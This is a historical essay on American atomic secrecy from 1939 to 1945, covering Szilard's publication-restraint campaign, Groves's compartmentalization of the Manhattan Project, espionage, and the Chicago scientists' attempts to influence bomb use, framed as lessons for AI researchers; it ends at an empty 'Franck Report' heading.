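# Secrecy and the weapons scientist: compartmentalization, born-secret classification and their lessons for AI researchers

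## Atomic secrecy before the Army took over, 1939–1942

Atomic secrecy is the set of rules controlling information about nuclear fission and nuclear weapons. In the United States it began in 1939 as a private appeal from one physicist to a few colleagues. The government took it over during the Second World War, and Congress wrote it into law in 1946. The rules decided what the scientists who did the research could know about how others would use their work, and what they could say about it and to whom. Researchers building frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, would face the same two questions if a government took over their work.

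*Loose Talk* (Shapin, 2021) defines a secret as something that some people know and others are meant not to know. Much of the history of atomic secrecy concerns who was meant not to know. In 1939 that was the physicists of Nazi Germany, and by 1945 it was also Congress and most of the people building the bomb.

Five terms recur throughout:

- Classification is a government's formal marking of information as secret, with legal limits on who may receive it. In the 1930s the British government declared a patent on the nuclear chain reaction secret, at the request of the inventor himself.
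- Clearance is official permission for a person to receive classified information of a given level. In early 1942 the United States Navy refused one to Arthur Compton, a leading figure in fission research, because he had signed petitions that it considered too radical, as the historian Alex Wellerstein recounts in *Documents from Restricted Data*.
- Need to know is the rule that even a cleared person receives only what his or her own task requires. Under it, a chemist who purified uranium could learn how pure the metal had to be, but not how the bomb worked.
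- Compartmentalization is the division of a project into units whose members may not share information with other units without permission. A physicist in Chicago, for example, would need permission to discuss bomb design with a colleague at another site.
- Prior restraint is a government order that stops speech before publication, as opposed to punishment afterwards. Wilson (2021), in *The conundrums of atomic secrecy*, describes a famous attempt at one: in 1979 the government went to federal court to keep the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb.

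Nuclear information had no legal category of its own until the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created one, Restricted Data.

### The Manhattan Project and its people

The Manhattan Project was the United States program to build the atomic bomb. It grew out of civilian research, came under Army command in the summer of 1942 and produced the bombs that destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. Most of the work took place at four sites. The Metallurgical Laboratory, or Met Lab, at the University of Chicago built the first nuclear reactor. Plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, separated uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, from the common uranium-238. Reactors at Hanford, Washington, made plutonium, an artificial element that can also be used in a bomb. Los Alamos, an isolated laboratory in New Mexico, designed and assembled the weapons. According to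 Wellerstein, its planners chose isolation because they feared that nobody could control the flow of information at a university.

General Leslie Groves, an Army engineer, commanded the project from September 1942 and insisted on compartmentalization. Vannevar Bush, also an engineer, headed the Office of Scientific Research and Development, the civilian agency that ran American war research, including the uranium work before the Army took it over. James Conant, a chemist and the president of Harvard, worked closely with him. Compton, a physicist, directed the Met Lab. His staff included James Franck, a Nobel laureate who had left Germany in 1933, and the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard. J. Robert Oppenheimer, a theoretical physicist from Berkeley, directed Los Alamos. Szilard is the central figure in the years before 1942 because he had the idea of keeping fission research secret.

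### Szilard's appeal and the French refusal, 1939

Szilard had worried about the problem since 1933, when he saw that a nucleus which absorbed one neutron and gave off two could start a chain reaction. He took out the secret British patent to control the idea. In 1935 he also proposed to F. A. Lindemann, the head of physics at Oxford, that nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries should share dangerous results only among themselves. According to Spencer Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976), the fullest account of these years, leading British physicists thought the chain reaction unworkable (correctly, for the mechanisms Szilard then had in mind), suspected that he wanted the patent for money, and found secrecy alien to science.

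In January 1939 Szilard, by then in New York, learned that chemists in Berlin had split the uranium nucleus with neutrons. If the splitting released new neutrons, a chain reaction was possible after all. He asked his colleague Isidor Rabi to urge Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep quiet about it. Fermi replied "Nuts!" He called the chance of a chain reaction remote, and when Rabi pressed him he put it at ten percent. Rabi answered that ten percent was not remote if people might die of it. Szilard wrote in his "Reminiscences", published in *The Intellectual Migration*, that he and Fermi both meant to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing the possibility down, while he himself thought it meant assuming the worst and preparing for it.

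On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris, whose laboratory was the most likely to find the neutrons first. He explained that a bomb might follow, suggested that physicists might have to stop publishing, and promised to send a cable if his colleagues agreed on anything. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Paris, about his fission research and a refugee who needed help, but he didn't mention secrecy. No cable came, and the French found the neutrons and published their results.

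The Columbia physicists had meanwhile seen the neutrons too. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, on 16 March, the day after German troops marched into what remained of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, then persuaded Fermi to delay publication. Fermi thought publishing was basic to scientific morality, but he agreed to go along with the majority. When he heard about the French paper, he considered the matter settled in favor of publishing. Szilard disagreed, because the number of neutrons per fission, on which a chain reaction depended, was still unpublished. He argued that continued American silence would force Joliot-Curie to stop publishing too, since otherwise the Americans would see French results while the French saw none of theirs.

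On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a plan to Paris. Authors would still send papers to journals, to establish the date of each discovery and who deserved credit for it. Editors would delay publication, and manuscripts would circulate among cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark. The British physicists Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft promised support. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr doubted that a bomb was feasible or could be kept secret, but he went along with the plan.

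Most of those who pushed the scheme were refugees from Central Europe. German chemists had discovered fission, and the refugees expected a war in which Germany might have the bomb first. "We were very much afraid of the Nazis," Weisskopf recalled, adding that they thought the attempt hopeless but still felt they had to make it. Native-born Americans came to the idea later. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official history by the physicist Henry Smyth that the government released in 1945, explains that they were so unused to military applications of their science that they hardly realized what needed to be done. The secrecy the émigrés accepted was mild by later standards. Physicists in friendly countries would still have known everything their colleagues knew, and would only have had to delay publishing it.

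Joliot-Curie's group answered around 5 April that the proposal was "very reasonable but comes too late", and shortly afterwards said that it would publish. Its members later gave several reasons. Joliot-Curie believed in the international fellowship of science. The pact was unprecedented and, as far as the Paris group could tell, came from two refugees loosely attached to the Columbia group, so the French doubted that everyone would keep it. If others published first, the French might lose the funding they needed for industrial nuclear power, which they expected much sooner than a bomb. They also did not believe that manuscripts circulating among four countries could be kept from the Germans and Soviets.

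A mistaken American press release also contributed to the refusal. It said that a laboratory in Washington had already announced the French discovery, but that laboratory had seen a different and harmless kind of neutron, and it had since promised to cooperate. The Smyth Report, the official history, attributes the refusal to a paper in the *Physical Review*, but the cables that Weart found cite the press release.

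George Pegram, the Columbia dean who had to settle the dispute between Fermi and Szilard, then allowed the American papers to be published. By Szilard's account, this decision too rested on an error. Rabi had discovered that a physicist in Illinois knew the Columbia results and concluded that they had leaked, but Szilard himself had told the physicist and sworn him to secrecy.

On 22 April *Nature* published the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). Many physicists now took the chain reaction seriously. George Thomson warned the British government, and two separate letters from physicists and chemists reached ministries in Berlin. Weart concludes that the French paper set off official research programs in Britain and Germany, and perhaps in the Soviet Union. On that evidence, Szilard was right about the effects of publication, but he could not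 prevent it.

### Physicists as their own censors, 1940

From September 1939, the war stopped publication of fission research in Britain, France and Germany. Publication continued in the neutral United States, and the government did not intervene. A presidential committee on uranium had existed since October 1939 under Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards. When Szilard raised secrecy at its meeting in April 1940, the only response was an admiral's suggestion that the scientists might censor themselves. Szilard had already told Briggs that young physicists who kept their work secret would give up the papers they needed to build a career. He proposed a special fund to pay them extra.

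He also began with his own work. In February 1940 he sent the *Physical Review* a paper showing that a reactor of uranium and graphite would probably work, and asked the editor to hold it. The paper was also used to put pressure on the government. Albert Einstein, whose letter to President Roosevelt had led to the Briggs committee, let the White House know that the paper would be published unless someone decided to stop it.

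The most consequential decision to withhold a result came that spring. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing them, and Fermi had found that carbon absorbs very few, so ordinary graphite would do. Szilard asked him to keep the figure secret, and Fermi lost his temper. But Pegram had changed his mind since 1939, and Fermi complied. Later in 1940 German physicists made their own measurement, wrongly found that carbon absorbed too many neutrons, and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. The American figure would have contradicted theirs. Weart says only that publishing it "might conceivably" have changed the course of the war, and nobody can test that. Without the American figure, British researchers also thought carbon an unlikely choice, following French refugees who favored heavy water.

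Self-censorship worked only when authors recognized that their results were dangerous. Louis Turner of Princeton agreed to withhold a paper predicting that a reactor would turn uranium-238 into a new element, later named plutonium, that could itself undergo fission. Soon afterward, the *Physical Review* of 15 June 1940 published a report by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson of Berkeley on the first step of that process. They had not connected their work with fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested the publication.

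Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, arranged for papers to be reviewed before publication. That spring he got the National Research Council, an advisory body of scientists, to set up a committee on publications, and he took charge of its work on uranium. Editors sent him papers they had doubts about publishing, he mailed them to his subcommittee, and he told the editors what it had decided. He promised authors that their papers would eventually be published with the original date and an acknowledgment of their public spirit. Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, wrote to Breit that six months earlier he would have opposed any such procedure. According to the National Academies' *The Academy in World War II*, 237 journals were cooperating within a year, in every field that bore on defense.

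No law required any of this, and the arrangements were informal. In AIP's interview *Gregory Breit* (1975), Breit recalls that he named his subcommittee for isotopes to avoid mentioning uranium, and that he consulted physicists he trusted although nobody had cleared them. He left Szilard out because of prejudice against him. The promise to authors was kept, at least for the largest discovery of the period, plutonium. Glenn Seaborg's group at Berkeley discovered it in December 1940, and APS News (2024) reports that the group's papers on the discovery appeared in the *Physical Review* in April 1946.

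### What Soviet physicists read into the silence

The review kept results out of print, but the public could see that results were being withheld. TIME reported during the war that American journals had adopted "voluntary censorship" and that the *Physical Review* had gone from two issues a month to one for lack of nonsecret research.

In 1940 the Soviet physicist Georgii Flerov helped discover that uranium nuclei sometimes split without a neutron to trigger them. After Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, he served in an air force unit and used his spare hours to look for new work on uranium in foreign journals. He found none, and inferred that the subject had become a military secret and that other countries were therefore building a bomb. He wrote to the physicist Igor Kurchatov, to the government's science chief Sergei Kaftanov and, in April 1942, to Stalin.

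According to the biographical entry *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich*, Kaftanov later remembered the letters as one of the essential reasons for the Soviet decision to start a bomb program. A 1995 review of the historian David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* in The New York Review of Books suggested that the letter to Stalin would probably not have been enough by itself. The order of events supports that view. In a 2018 interview for the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, Holloway said that a spy had delivered a British government report on the feasibility of a bomb to Moscow by October 1941. Officials did nothing with it, partly because the German army was approaching the city and partly because Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trick. Stalin then received further intelligence, about German work, and on 28 September 1942 he signed the order for a uranium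 project.

Soviet physicists had also thought of a weapon without being prompted by the silence in the journals. *Letter from V.A. Maslov to People's Commissar of Defence of USSR* (Maslov, 1941) urged a military program before the invasion, over the objections of leading Moscow scientists. Two other Soviet physicists, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton, had calculated that a bomb would need ten kilograms of uranium, with the help of a paper that Rudolf Peierls, a refugee physicist in England, had published openly in 1939. Flerov inferred from the gap in the journals that a secret project existed, but his colleagues had already learned some of the physics from Peierls's paper.

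### From voluntary review to government control

The government took control as it began to fund the work, and it first shut out the scientists who had asked for secrecy. In the spring of 1940 Briggs planned a meeting without Szilard and Fermi, saying the matters were secret, though both eventually attended. In June he convened a technical advisory group that included both men, but told them at its first session that it would dissolve that day. He explained that if the research failed, Congress might investigate, and it would look bad to have spent public money on the advice of people who were not long-standing citizens. Eugene Wigner, a Hungarian-born physicist and recent citizen, replied politely that he would work for the government on any defense problem except uranium.

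That same month Roosevelt placed the uranium committee under Bush. By November 1941 the government had approved sixteen research projects at universities and companies, and as war work absorbed most of the country's physicists, Breit's reviewers had almost nothing left to review. In the autumn of 1941 Roosevelt confined discussion of general policy on the bomb to himself, the Vice President, the Secretary of War, the Army Chief of Staff, Bush and Conant. The physicists doing the research thus lost their place in discussions of its purpose before the Army had any part in running it.

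In a letter of February 1942, Bush overrode the Navy's refusal to clear Compton. He reasoned that the secret was already imperfect, because newspapers and journals had speculated about fission, and that a doubtful physicist was safer inside the project, under oath and observation, than outside and free to talk. If a bomb came within reach, he added, it would be wise to put "practically every physicist in the country" who knew the subject under the same control. Wellerstein reads the letter as evidence that Bush valued secrecy as a way to control people. Two weeks later Roosevelt approved the move toward building a weapon and asked for "absolute secrecy". The men who ran the Manhattan Project took this to cover even the project's existence. Flerov was about to report that existence to Stalin, based on evidence from the journals.

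## Compartmentalization and the dispute at Chicago, 1942–1945

The civilian committee that took over the uranium work in June 1940 already practiced compartmentalization. It had copied Army and Navy security regulations, which required it to divide information among its staff, classify sensitive papers and obtain a clearance for every employee. According to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, the civilians applied compartmentalization mainly to research organizations. The Army extended it to almost every part of the project, including factory blueprints and orders for raw materials.

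### Who could know what

The Manhattan District, the Army unit that ran the project, based its regulations on "need to know." Supervisors enforced this by organizing people into small teams, whose members could not inspect or discuss another team's work. Everyone signed a pledge of silence and wore a badge with a photograph, a job title and a clearance level. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Security and Secrecy* (2014) reports that construction workers and junior technical staff generally wore red or blue badges and learned only what they needed, while senior scientists wore white badges and generally knew that the goal was an atomic bomb. Nobody could travel between sites without Groves's permission.

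When two sites needed each other's results, they worked under a written agreement that specified what they could exchange and how. Exchanging anything else required special permission from Groves or the district engineer, the officer who ran the District day to day. In June 1943 Groves met Compton and Oppenheimer to settle the terms between Chicago and Los Alamos. The two laboratories could share only information that would help the work at both, and nothing about production reactors, weapons or schedules. Only people named in the agreement could take part, and they had to use formal reports, secret letters or visits. For the most sensitive matters and doubtful cases, Oppenheimer or a designated group leader had to go to Chicago in person, and nobody from Chicago could go to Los Alamos to ask. Richard Tolman, Groves's scientific adviser, worried that the terms were too strict, and within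 weeks Oppenheimer and Teller thought that Los Alamos had too little contact with the other sites.

The rules went further in the factories. Officials broke up the blueprints of the production plants so that no one could infer much from a single sheet. They told suppliers not to make and assemble a piece of equipment in the same place, and told plant managers to divide orders for raw materials among several firms. Most workers knew only about their own site, and in general they didn't know what it made. At the electromagnetic plant in Oak Ridge, which separated uranium-235 with large magnets, officials gave the staff a plausible but false account of the process and the product, and said they were sharing it only to help people do their jobs.

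Goldberg (1995) reports in *Big Science* that the project employed more than 160,000 people at its peak, in late 1944 and early 1945. The largest regular meeting where the whole bomb was discussed drew about 400. Many scientists in Chicago also knew what they were working toward, but those who knew were still a very small part of the workforce. Robert Hutchins, the president of the University of Chicago, had housed the Met Lab on his campus for three years before Szilard told him, in the spring of 1945, that a bomb was close.

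Groves applied the same rule to Congress. For two years the project drew on general Army funds, so legislators did not have to know about it. By early 1944 it needed at least $600 million for the coming fiscal year, and Roosevelt agreed that the party leaders had to be told something. Secretary of War Henry Stimson, Bush and General George Marshall, the Army Chief of Staff, briefed three House leaders in February, and four senators heard the same briefing in June. These seven, out of 531 members of Congress, agreed to keep the others from discussing what the money was for. In February 1945 Albert Engel, a Michigan congressman, refused to approve the next year's funds on trust. Stimson persuaded him not to object on the House floor by promising him a visit to some of the project's outlying installations, and in May Engel and four colleagues toured Oak Ridge.

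The press was harder to manage, because a request for silence could reveal the subject. Groves hesitated for that reason when Bush proposed adding atomic energy to the voluntary censorship code that newspapers and broadcasters followed. He gave in, and in June 1943 the Office of Censorship asked every editor in the country not to mention atomic fission, uranium or certain other elements, including plutonium. Army readers checked some 370 newspapers and 70 magazines for slips.

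### Groves's reasons

The Army wanted to hide the Allies' interest in a bomb from Germany, partly because the knowledge might speed up German work, and to use the weapon with complete surprise. Groves called compartmentalization "the very heart of security". He wrote after the war that each person should know "everything he needed to know to do his job and nothing else".

Groves also believed that the rule made people work faster, because it made them "stick to their knitting" and reminded them that the project existed to deliver a product, not to satisfy their curiosity. In a 1965 interview with the journalist Stephane Groueff, published by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History as *General Leslie Groves's Interview*, he said that scientists and development engineers had to stop searching for perfection, because as soon as a device was nearly perfect somebody would think of an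 improvement. He compared the bomb to a car whose maker cannot change the shape of the fender two months before the model goes on sale. If putting off a decision would delay the project, he made the decision, however little data he had.

*Who Was the Man Behind the Manhattan Project?* (Isenstein, 1995) quotes the historian Stanley Goldberg calling Groves "a genius at putting large organizations together", whereas most histories of the project portrayed him as a small-minded Army bureaucrat. In Isenstein's account, Groves cut an apparently endless task into manageable pieces and put them back together. Goldberg writes in *Groves and the Scientists* (1995) that Groves understood that the scientists' contribution was crucial but was one of many critical components. The figures in *Big Science* support this. An expert committee had estimated in 1941 that a bomb would cost $133 million. Groves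 committed more than half a billion dollars in his first three months, skipped the pilot plants that industry would normally have built for untried processes, and ended up spending over $2 billion.

This argument is persuasive for most of the 160,000. A firm could make pumps or pipes to specification without knowing any nuclear physics, and explaining the purpose to thousands of suppliers would have taken time and weakened secrecy for little gain. But the method depends on someone at the top knowing which pieces belong together. That is reasonable to expect in a factory, but in research, people often find out which results bear on each other only by talking. In 1942 this mattered most at the Chicago laboratory.

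### Groves and Szilard

Groves first visited the Met Lab on 5 October 1942, within weeks of taking command. Conant had warned him to expect trouble from Szilard, who wanted scientists to run the project and, by Conant's account, resented being under two men who were not nuclear physicists. Groves recalls in Manhattan Project Voices' *General Leslie Groves's Interview* that at an early meeting the physicists worked out on a blackboard how much material a bomb would need, and he found their figures very hard to follow. He was more confident about the reactor. The laboratory was considering four or five ways to cool it. After an hour with Szilard, Groves ruled out all but two and largely settled on helium. Engineers at DuPont, the chemical company that was to build the reactors, later found problems with helium and chose water. Groves still thought he had been right to narrow the field, since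 the laboratory's scientists had been "scattering their shots in all directions".

Szilard had been complaining about the laboratory's organization before Groves arrived. On 3 September Szilard (1942) sent Compton several memoranda, including one on the production of uranium metal, which was far behind. He wrote that nobody had clear authority over production, and that he had somewhat exceeded his own authority by asking a beryllium manufacturer to try its process on uranium. He proposed small task forces that would cut across the laboratory's divisions, each with one job and a person who gave it full attention. In another memorandum from this period, he wrote that he had still not received a definite clearance for his work. He could not discuss "autocatalytic" explosion, in which the explosion itself would strengthen the chain reaction, with old friends such as Wigner and Teller, although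 he had proposed the idea himself.

Compton instead gave engineers responsibility for designing the production reactors on 22 October, and told Szilard that he hoped to relieve him of the division he headed. Four days later he asked Szilard to leave Chicago within 48 hours. According to *Aide Memoir* (Szilard, 1942), Compton's reason was that Szilard's presence made it very difficult to organize the collaboration between physicists and engineers. Compton suggested that he work from Columbia on an adequate salary. Szilard answered that he could do little of use there, so the salary would amount to a pension, and that he would rather have royalties on his inventions. On 28 October Compton offered him a separate group at another institute in Chicago. Szilard called this exile, refused it too, and remained at the Met Lab.

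That same month Groves drafted a letter to the Attorney General calling Szilard an "enemy alien" (Hungary was at war with the United States) and proposing to intern him until the war ended. Compton stopped him from sending it with a hasty telegram, according to the Department of Energy's *Leo Szilard*. Compton evidently wanted Szilard removed from the laboratory but not interned.

Groves kept Szilard under surveillance. In June 1943 security officials recommended ending it because they had found nothing, but Groves ordered them to continue "despite the barrenness of the results". He argued that one letter or telephone call every three months would be enough to pass on vital information. By this reasoning, surveillance could never clear Szilard. *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945* shows that Groves was still collecting material for a case against him that month.

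Groves's grievance against Szilard was partly about morale. Groves valued Wigner, who led the theoretical work on the reactors, and he gave lunches in downtown hotels to win over the Chicago scientists. His officer in Chicago would report that Wigner was much happier, but then Szilard would visit Wigner's office and undo the effect within ten minutes. Groves called Szilard "a distinct menace to our success". He thought the two men must have been speaking a Hungarian dialect, because someone would have overheard them if they had spoken German.

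John Manley, a physicist who knew both men, gave a kinder account of Szilard in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *John Manley's Interview (1965)*. He thought Szilard was brilliant and widely respected. He also remembered him as a "floater" who was always taking people out for coffee to plead for some change in the organization, and said that nobody in his right mind would have put Szilard in charge of anything. Szilard's conflict with his superiors therefore cannot have been only about secrecy. He also wanted scientists to direct the project, and he was bad at working in an organization run by anyone else.

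The patent dispute was also about control. Szilard and Fermi had invented the uranium-graphite reactor before the government funded their research, so the government did not own the rights. In 1940 the scientists had proposed a public corporation in which they would be represented, and Szilard had suggested that they all give it their patents for free. The government never set up the corporation, so from late 1942 Szilard asked for compensation and suggested that a small committee under Bush or Conant could set the amount. He would keep a fraction and give the rest to a nonprofit run by scientists, to fund research too uncertain to attract other money. In one draft he wrote that he had avoided patents until then because he expected the bombs to be used and wanted to be sure that money played no part in his attitude.

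In March 1944 Szilard (1944) sent Compton another complaint. Compton had asked him that day whether a liquid lead-bismuth alloy could safely touch beryllium. Szilard replied that he had asked the laboratory's metallurgist to investigate this the previous November, but the metallurgist had refused because his directives put all efforts into the water-cooled reactor. Szilard wrote that directives could reasonably govern ninety percent of the work, but that the rest needed protection from them, or the laboratory would lack the evidence for its next decisions. The delay came from the policy of keeping scientists on task, which Groves regarded as one of the benefits of compartmentalization, and not from a secrecy rule.

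### Open meetings at Los Alamos

Oppenheimer persuaded Groves to accept a different arrangement at Los Alamos. He insisted that scientists had to exchange ideas to solve hard problems. He held a weekly colloquium for those with white badges, and Manley recalled that about 400 people came. A speaker spent an hour reporting on one group's progress, and questions could take another hour. New arrivals heard lectures on the problems of the bomb, most of them by the physicist Robert Serber.

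This freedom did not extend beyond the site. Censors read the mail, and Oppenheimer decided policy with a council of division leaders, not in the colloquium. Scientists still had far more freedom than at Chicago, partly because the site was isolated and it was safer to share information with people who could not easily leave. Some nevertheless found the restrictions intolerable. Edward Condon, a physicist from Westinghouse, left after a month. He wrote that he found the security policy morbidly depressing and that working under it was like doing an extremely difficult job "with three hands tied behind your back".

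In the summer of 1944 the laboratory discovered that its plutonium would not work in the simplest bomb design, in which a gun fires one piece of the metal into another. One isotope in the plutonium gives off neutrons spontaneously, and these would have started the chain reaction before the pieces came together. Groves had already committed more than $500 million to making plutonium. The only known alternative was implosion, which uses ordinary explosives to squeeze the metal from all sides, and a small group had been working on it without much success. Goldberg reports that the laboratory reorganized itself around implosion within two weeks, and the new design worked a year later.

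A laboratory of isolated teams probably could not have changed direction so quickly, since its members would first have had to learn what the problem was. But Los Alamos also had unlimited priority for staff and materials, so its success cannot show how much the colloquia contributed.

### What the rules cost

Szilard gave the best-known estimate of the delay. After the war, he told a committee of Congress that compartmentalization had kept scientists from realizing that the project could produce enough uranium-235 for bombs. "We could have had it eighteen months earlier," he testified. The scientists had not put two and two together, he said, "because the two two's were in a different compartment".

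The events Szilard described happened before Groves arrived. Szilard (1968) explains in *Reminiscences* that the chemist Harold Urey was studying how to separate uranium-235 at Columbia, where Szilard and Fermi also worked, but had orders not to discuss large-scale separation with them. Neither physicist had a general clearance for the uranium work, and in January 1942 Szilard noted in a draft letter to Compton that Fermi was rather sensitive about this. The Americans therefore failed to see that a uranium bomb was practical until British colleagues, who were less compartmentalized, pointed it out.

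The figure of eighteen months is probably too high. Szilard places Urey's orders after November 1940, when Columbia received its government contract, and Bush had a favorable report on the bomb by late 1941, so the orders can have delayed that decision by about a year at most. An earlier insight might not have led to earlier action either, because Bush and Conant were skeptical about a bomb for much of 1941, and the first expert committee Bush consulted recommended only $350,000 and six more months of research. Still, the episode is good evidence that the rule could hide an important conclusion from everyone capable of drawing it.

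There is no comparable figure for the years under Groves, only the judgment of participants. Compton suggested in December 1942 that more of the responsible scientists should be exempt from compartmentalization. British scientists who arrived late that year thought the Americans had already carried it too far for efficient work, and soon noticed that it was also a convenient excuse for withholding information from them. By early 1944 most of the staff had accepted it. Franck, a leading scientist at Chicago, said in September 1945 that the Army officers had been unrelenting about secrecy and "had to be", but that the country had paid a "stiff price" in wasted talent and lost time. Groves's claim that the rule saved time is also a participant's judgment, since he never had to run the project without it.

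The rule could also be dangerous. Richard Feynman, then a young theorist at Los Alamos, later recounted that his colleague Emilio Segrè visited Oak Ridge and saw workers moving large containers of uranium dissolved in water. The staff planned to handle uranium enriched in the 235 isotope the same way. The Army officers in charge knew roughly how much metal a bomb required and believed the plant would never have that much in one place. They did not know that water slows neutrons, which makes them much more likely to cause fission, so a far smaller quantity in solution can start a chain reaction and release lethal radiation. Oppenheimer sent Feynman to explain. Feynman told the officers that Los Alamos could not take responsibility for the plant's safety unless its staff understood the danger. The officers agreed within minutes, Feynman explained how neutrons behave, and the engineers changed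 the plant's design. The people deciding what the staff needed to know had not understood enough physics to see that this knowledge was necessary for safety.

### Leaks and spies

Groves built his own counterintelligence force, with eleven offices from New York to Pasadena. Its agents posed as hotel clerks, electricians and gamblers, and one worked at a hotel desk for more than two years. The project's official history recorded more than 1,500 leaks, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Garwin on Strategic Security Challenges to the US* (2017). Most of the leaks agents traced came from carelessness or ignorance, but about a hundred cases involved espionage.

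Investigators had some success against Soviet intelligence. In 1943 counterintelligence agents of the Western Defense Command, the Army command for the Pacific coast, identified Berkeley laboratory employees who were passing information through Communist Party members to the Soviet vice consul in San Francisco. The laboratory dismissed them, and the Army drafted those it could and gave them harmless postings. By early 1944 a Soviet agent with engineering experience had found sources inside the Met Lab, and he sent considerable technical information to the Soviet consulate in New York before the FBI discovered him that April. One of the employees the Met Lab then dismissed was a reserve officer, whom the Army called up and posted to northern Canada before investigators found highly classified papers in his baggage.

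Substantial information did reach the Soviet Union, although the officials who wrote the project's history in 1944 believed that such prompt action had prevented any from getting out. Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist who had come to Los Alamos with the British team, gave the Soviet Union a large part of the technical knowledge of the bomb. Theodore Hall, an American physicist at the laboratory, was nineteen when he offered his knowledge to Soviet agents in 1944. David Greenglass, an Army sergeant there, passed on information through his brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg. According to the National Counterintelligence Center, project officials first learned of the Los Alamos espionage in the late summer of 1945. British authorities did not arrest Fuchs until early 1950.

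Groves could have cited this as proof that he was right, since the worst losses came from the site with the most open discussion. Compartmentalization does limit what any one spy can take, and Greenglass, who worked in a machine shop, had much less to offer than the two physicists. But stricter rules would not have kept the most valuable material from Fuchs, who needed it for his own work on the theory of implosion. Need-to-know rules cannot stop a disloyal person who needs the information for his job. Keeping such a person out depends on clearance, and the British had vouched for Fuchs.

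Project leaders found no German espionage. This is weak evidence that compartmentalization worked, because Germany had decided against a full-scale bomb program at about the time the Americans chose to build one, and may not have tried hard to spy on the Americans. The project kept its secret best from people inside the United States, and by the end of the war Soviet intelligence knew far more about the bomb than almost any member of Congress did.

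### What nobody told the scientists

Slow technical work hurt the project, so its managers made exceptions to compartmentalization when a problem became serious enough, as they did for the Los Alamos colloquia and the plant at Oak Ridge. Ignorance of how the government meant to use the bomb did not slow the work, because a physicist could design a reactor or measure a neutron without knowing those plans. Even when applied generously, Groves's rule therefore gave no scientist a claim to that information. The colloquia did not change this, because they dealt with technical progress.

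In September 1942 Szilard urged the Met Lab to pay more attention to the political side of the bomb. By the spring of 1945, with Germany close to defeat, he could no longer say what the work was for. He repeatedly asked Compton about the future of the project. Compton was worried too, but he had heard nothing about the government's intentions and did not know whether it had any. Szilard saw no point in going to Groves, Bush or Conant, and secrecy kept him and his colleagues from discussing the matter with any other official below the President.

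They also could not find out how much time they had. The 1943 agreement kept schedules from Chicago, and nobody there received official word of the first test in July 1945. Szilard guessed that the test was near when the Army stopped letting the Met Lab telephone Los Alamos. By then, some of the Chicago scientists were protesting against using the bomb on Japanese cities.

Even Oppenheimer, who knew the plans, had to wait for the result. He had sent Manley to Groves's office in Washington to report the news of Hiroshima to him at once. Manley knew by about seven in the evening that the bomb had worked, but Groves would not let him call until eleven the next morning. By the time Manley reached Oppenheimer, the news was on the radio.

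## The Franck Report and the Szilard petition, 1945

Between March and August 1945, scientists in Chicago tried to give the government their views on using the bomb on Japan. Szilard took a memorandum to a future Secretary of State in May, a committee under Franck sent Stimson a report in June, and in July about 150 people at Chicago and Oak Ridge signed petitions. Because of secrecy, they had to guess who was making the decision, and whatever they wrote became a secret document that the Army could withhold.

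### Szilard's visit to Byrnes

Szilard had once wanted the government to use the bomb. In January 1944, according to the Department of Energy, he urged Bush to speed up the work because the public would not understand the weapon's power, or make the sacrifices peace required, unless someone used it during the war. By March 1945 he had changed his mind, and in a memorandum for Roosevelt he warned of an arms race with the Soviet Union, suggested delaying the bomb's use, and asked for a cabinet-level committee where scientists could present their views to the government.

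Secrecy made the memorandum hard to deliver. Szilard recalls that Einstein wrote him a letter of introduction on 25 March without knowing its purpose, because Szilard could tell him only that there was trouble ahead. Eleanor Roosevelt offered Szilard an appointment for 8 May, but he could not send her the memorandum because it was considered secret. He showed it to Compton, expecting a scolding for going outside official channels, but Compton said he hoped the President would read it. Minutes later, news came over the radio that Roosevelt had died.

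Szilard knew nobody who could reach Harry Truman, the new President, but he reasoned that such a large project must employ someone from Kansas City, where Truman had his political roots. This approach got him an appointment at the White House on 25 May. Truman's appointments secretary read the memorandum and sent him on to James Byrnes, a former senator who was then a private citizen in South Carolina. Szilard took Urey and Walter Bartky, the associate director of the Met Lab. They did not understand why they were being sent to Byrnes, and wondered whether Truman meant to put him in charge of atomic research after the war. In fact, Byrnes was Truman's representative on the Interim Committee, which Stimson had set up early that month to advise on atomic policy. Byrnes became Secretary of State on 3 July, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History.

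By Szilard's account, recorded years later, the meeting went badly. He argued that using the bomb, or even testing it, would reveal it to the Soviet Union before the government had a policy. Byrnes replied that Groves had told him there was no uranium in Russia. Szilard answered that low-grade ore would do for bombs, and that nobody could responsibly claim the Soviet Union had none. Byrnes said that Congress would want to see results for the two billion dollars already spent. He also thought that displaying American power might make the Soviet Union more manageable in Eastern Europe, which left Szilard "completely flabbergasted". Szilard later conceded one point to Byrnes, that keeping the bomb secret would have served no purpose because the government would never have formed a policy without public pressure.

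On the way home Szilard saw Oppenheimer, who was in Washington for a meeting of the Interim Committee. Oppenheimer said the bomb had no military significance, but he thought the Russians would understand its use on Japan if the Americans told them beforehand. Szilard replied that they would "understand it only too well."

Groves summoned Bartky and told him that Szilard had committed a grave breach of security by giving a secret document to Byrnes, who did not know how to handle one. But Byrnes already sat on the committee considering how to use the bomb and was entitled to know everything in the memorandum, so the visitors had only bypassed Groves.

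### The Franck Report

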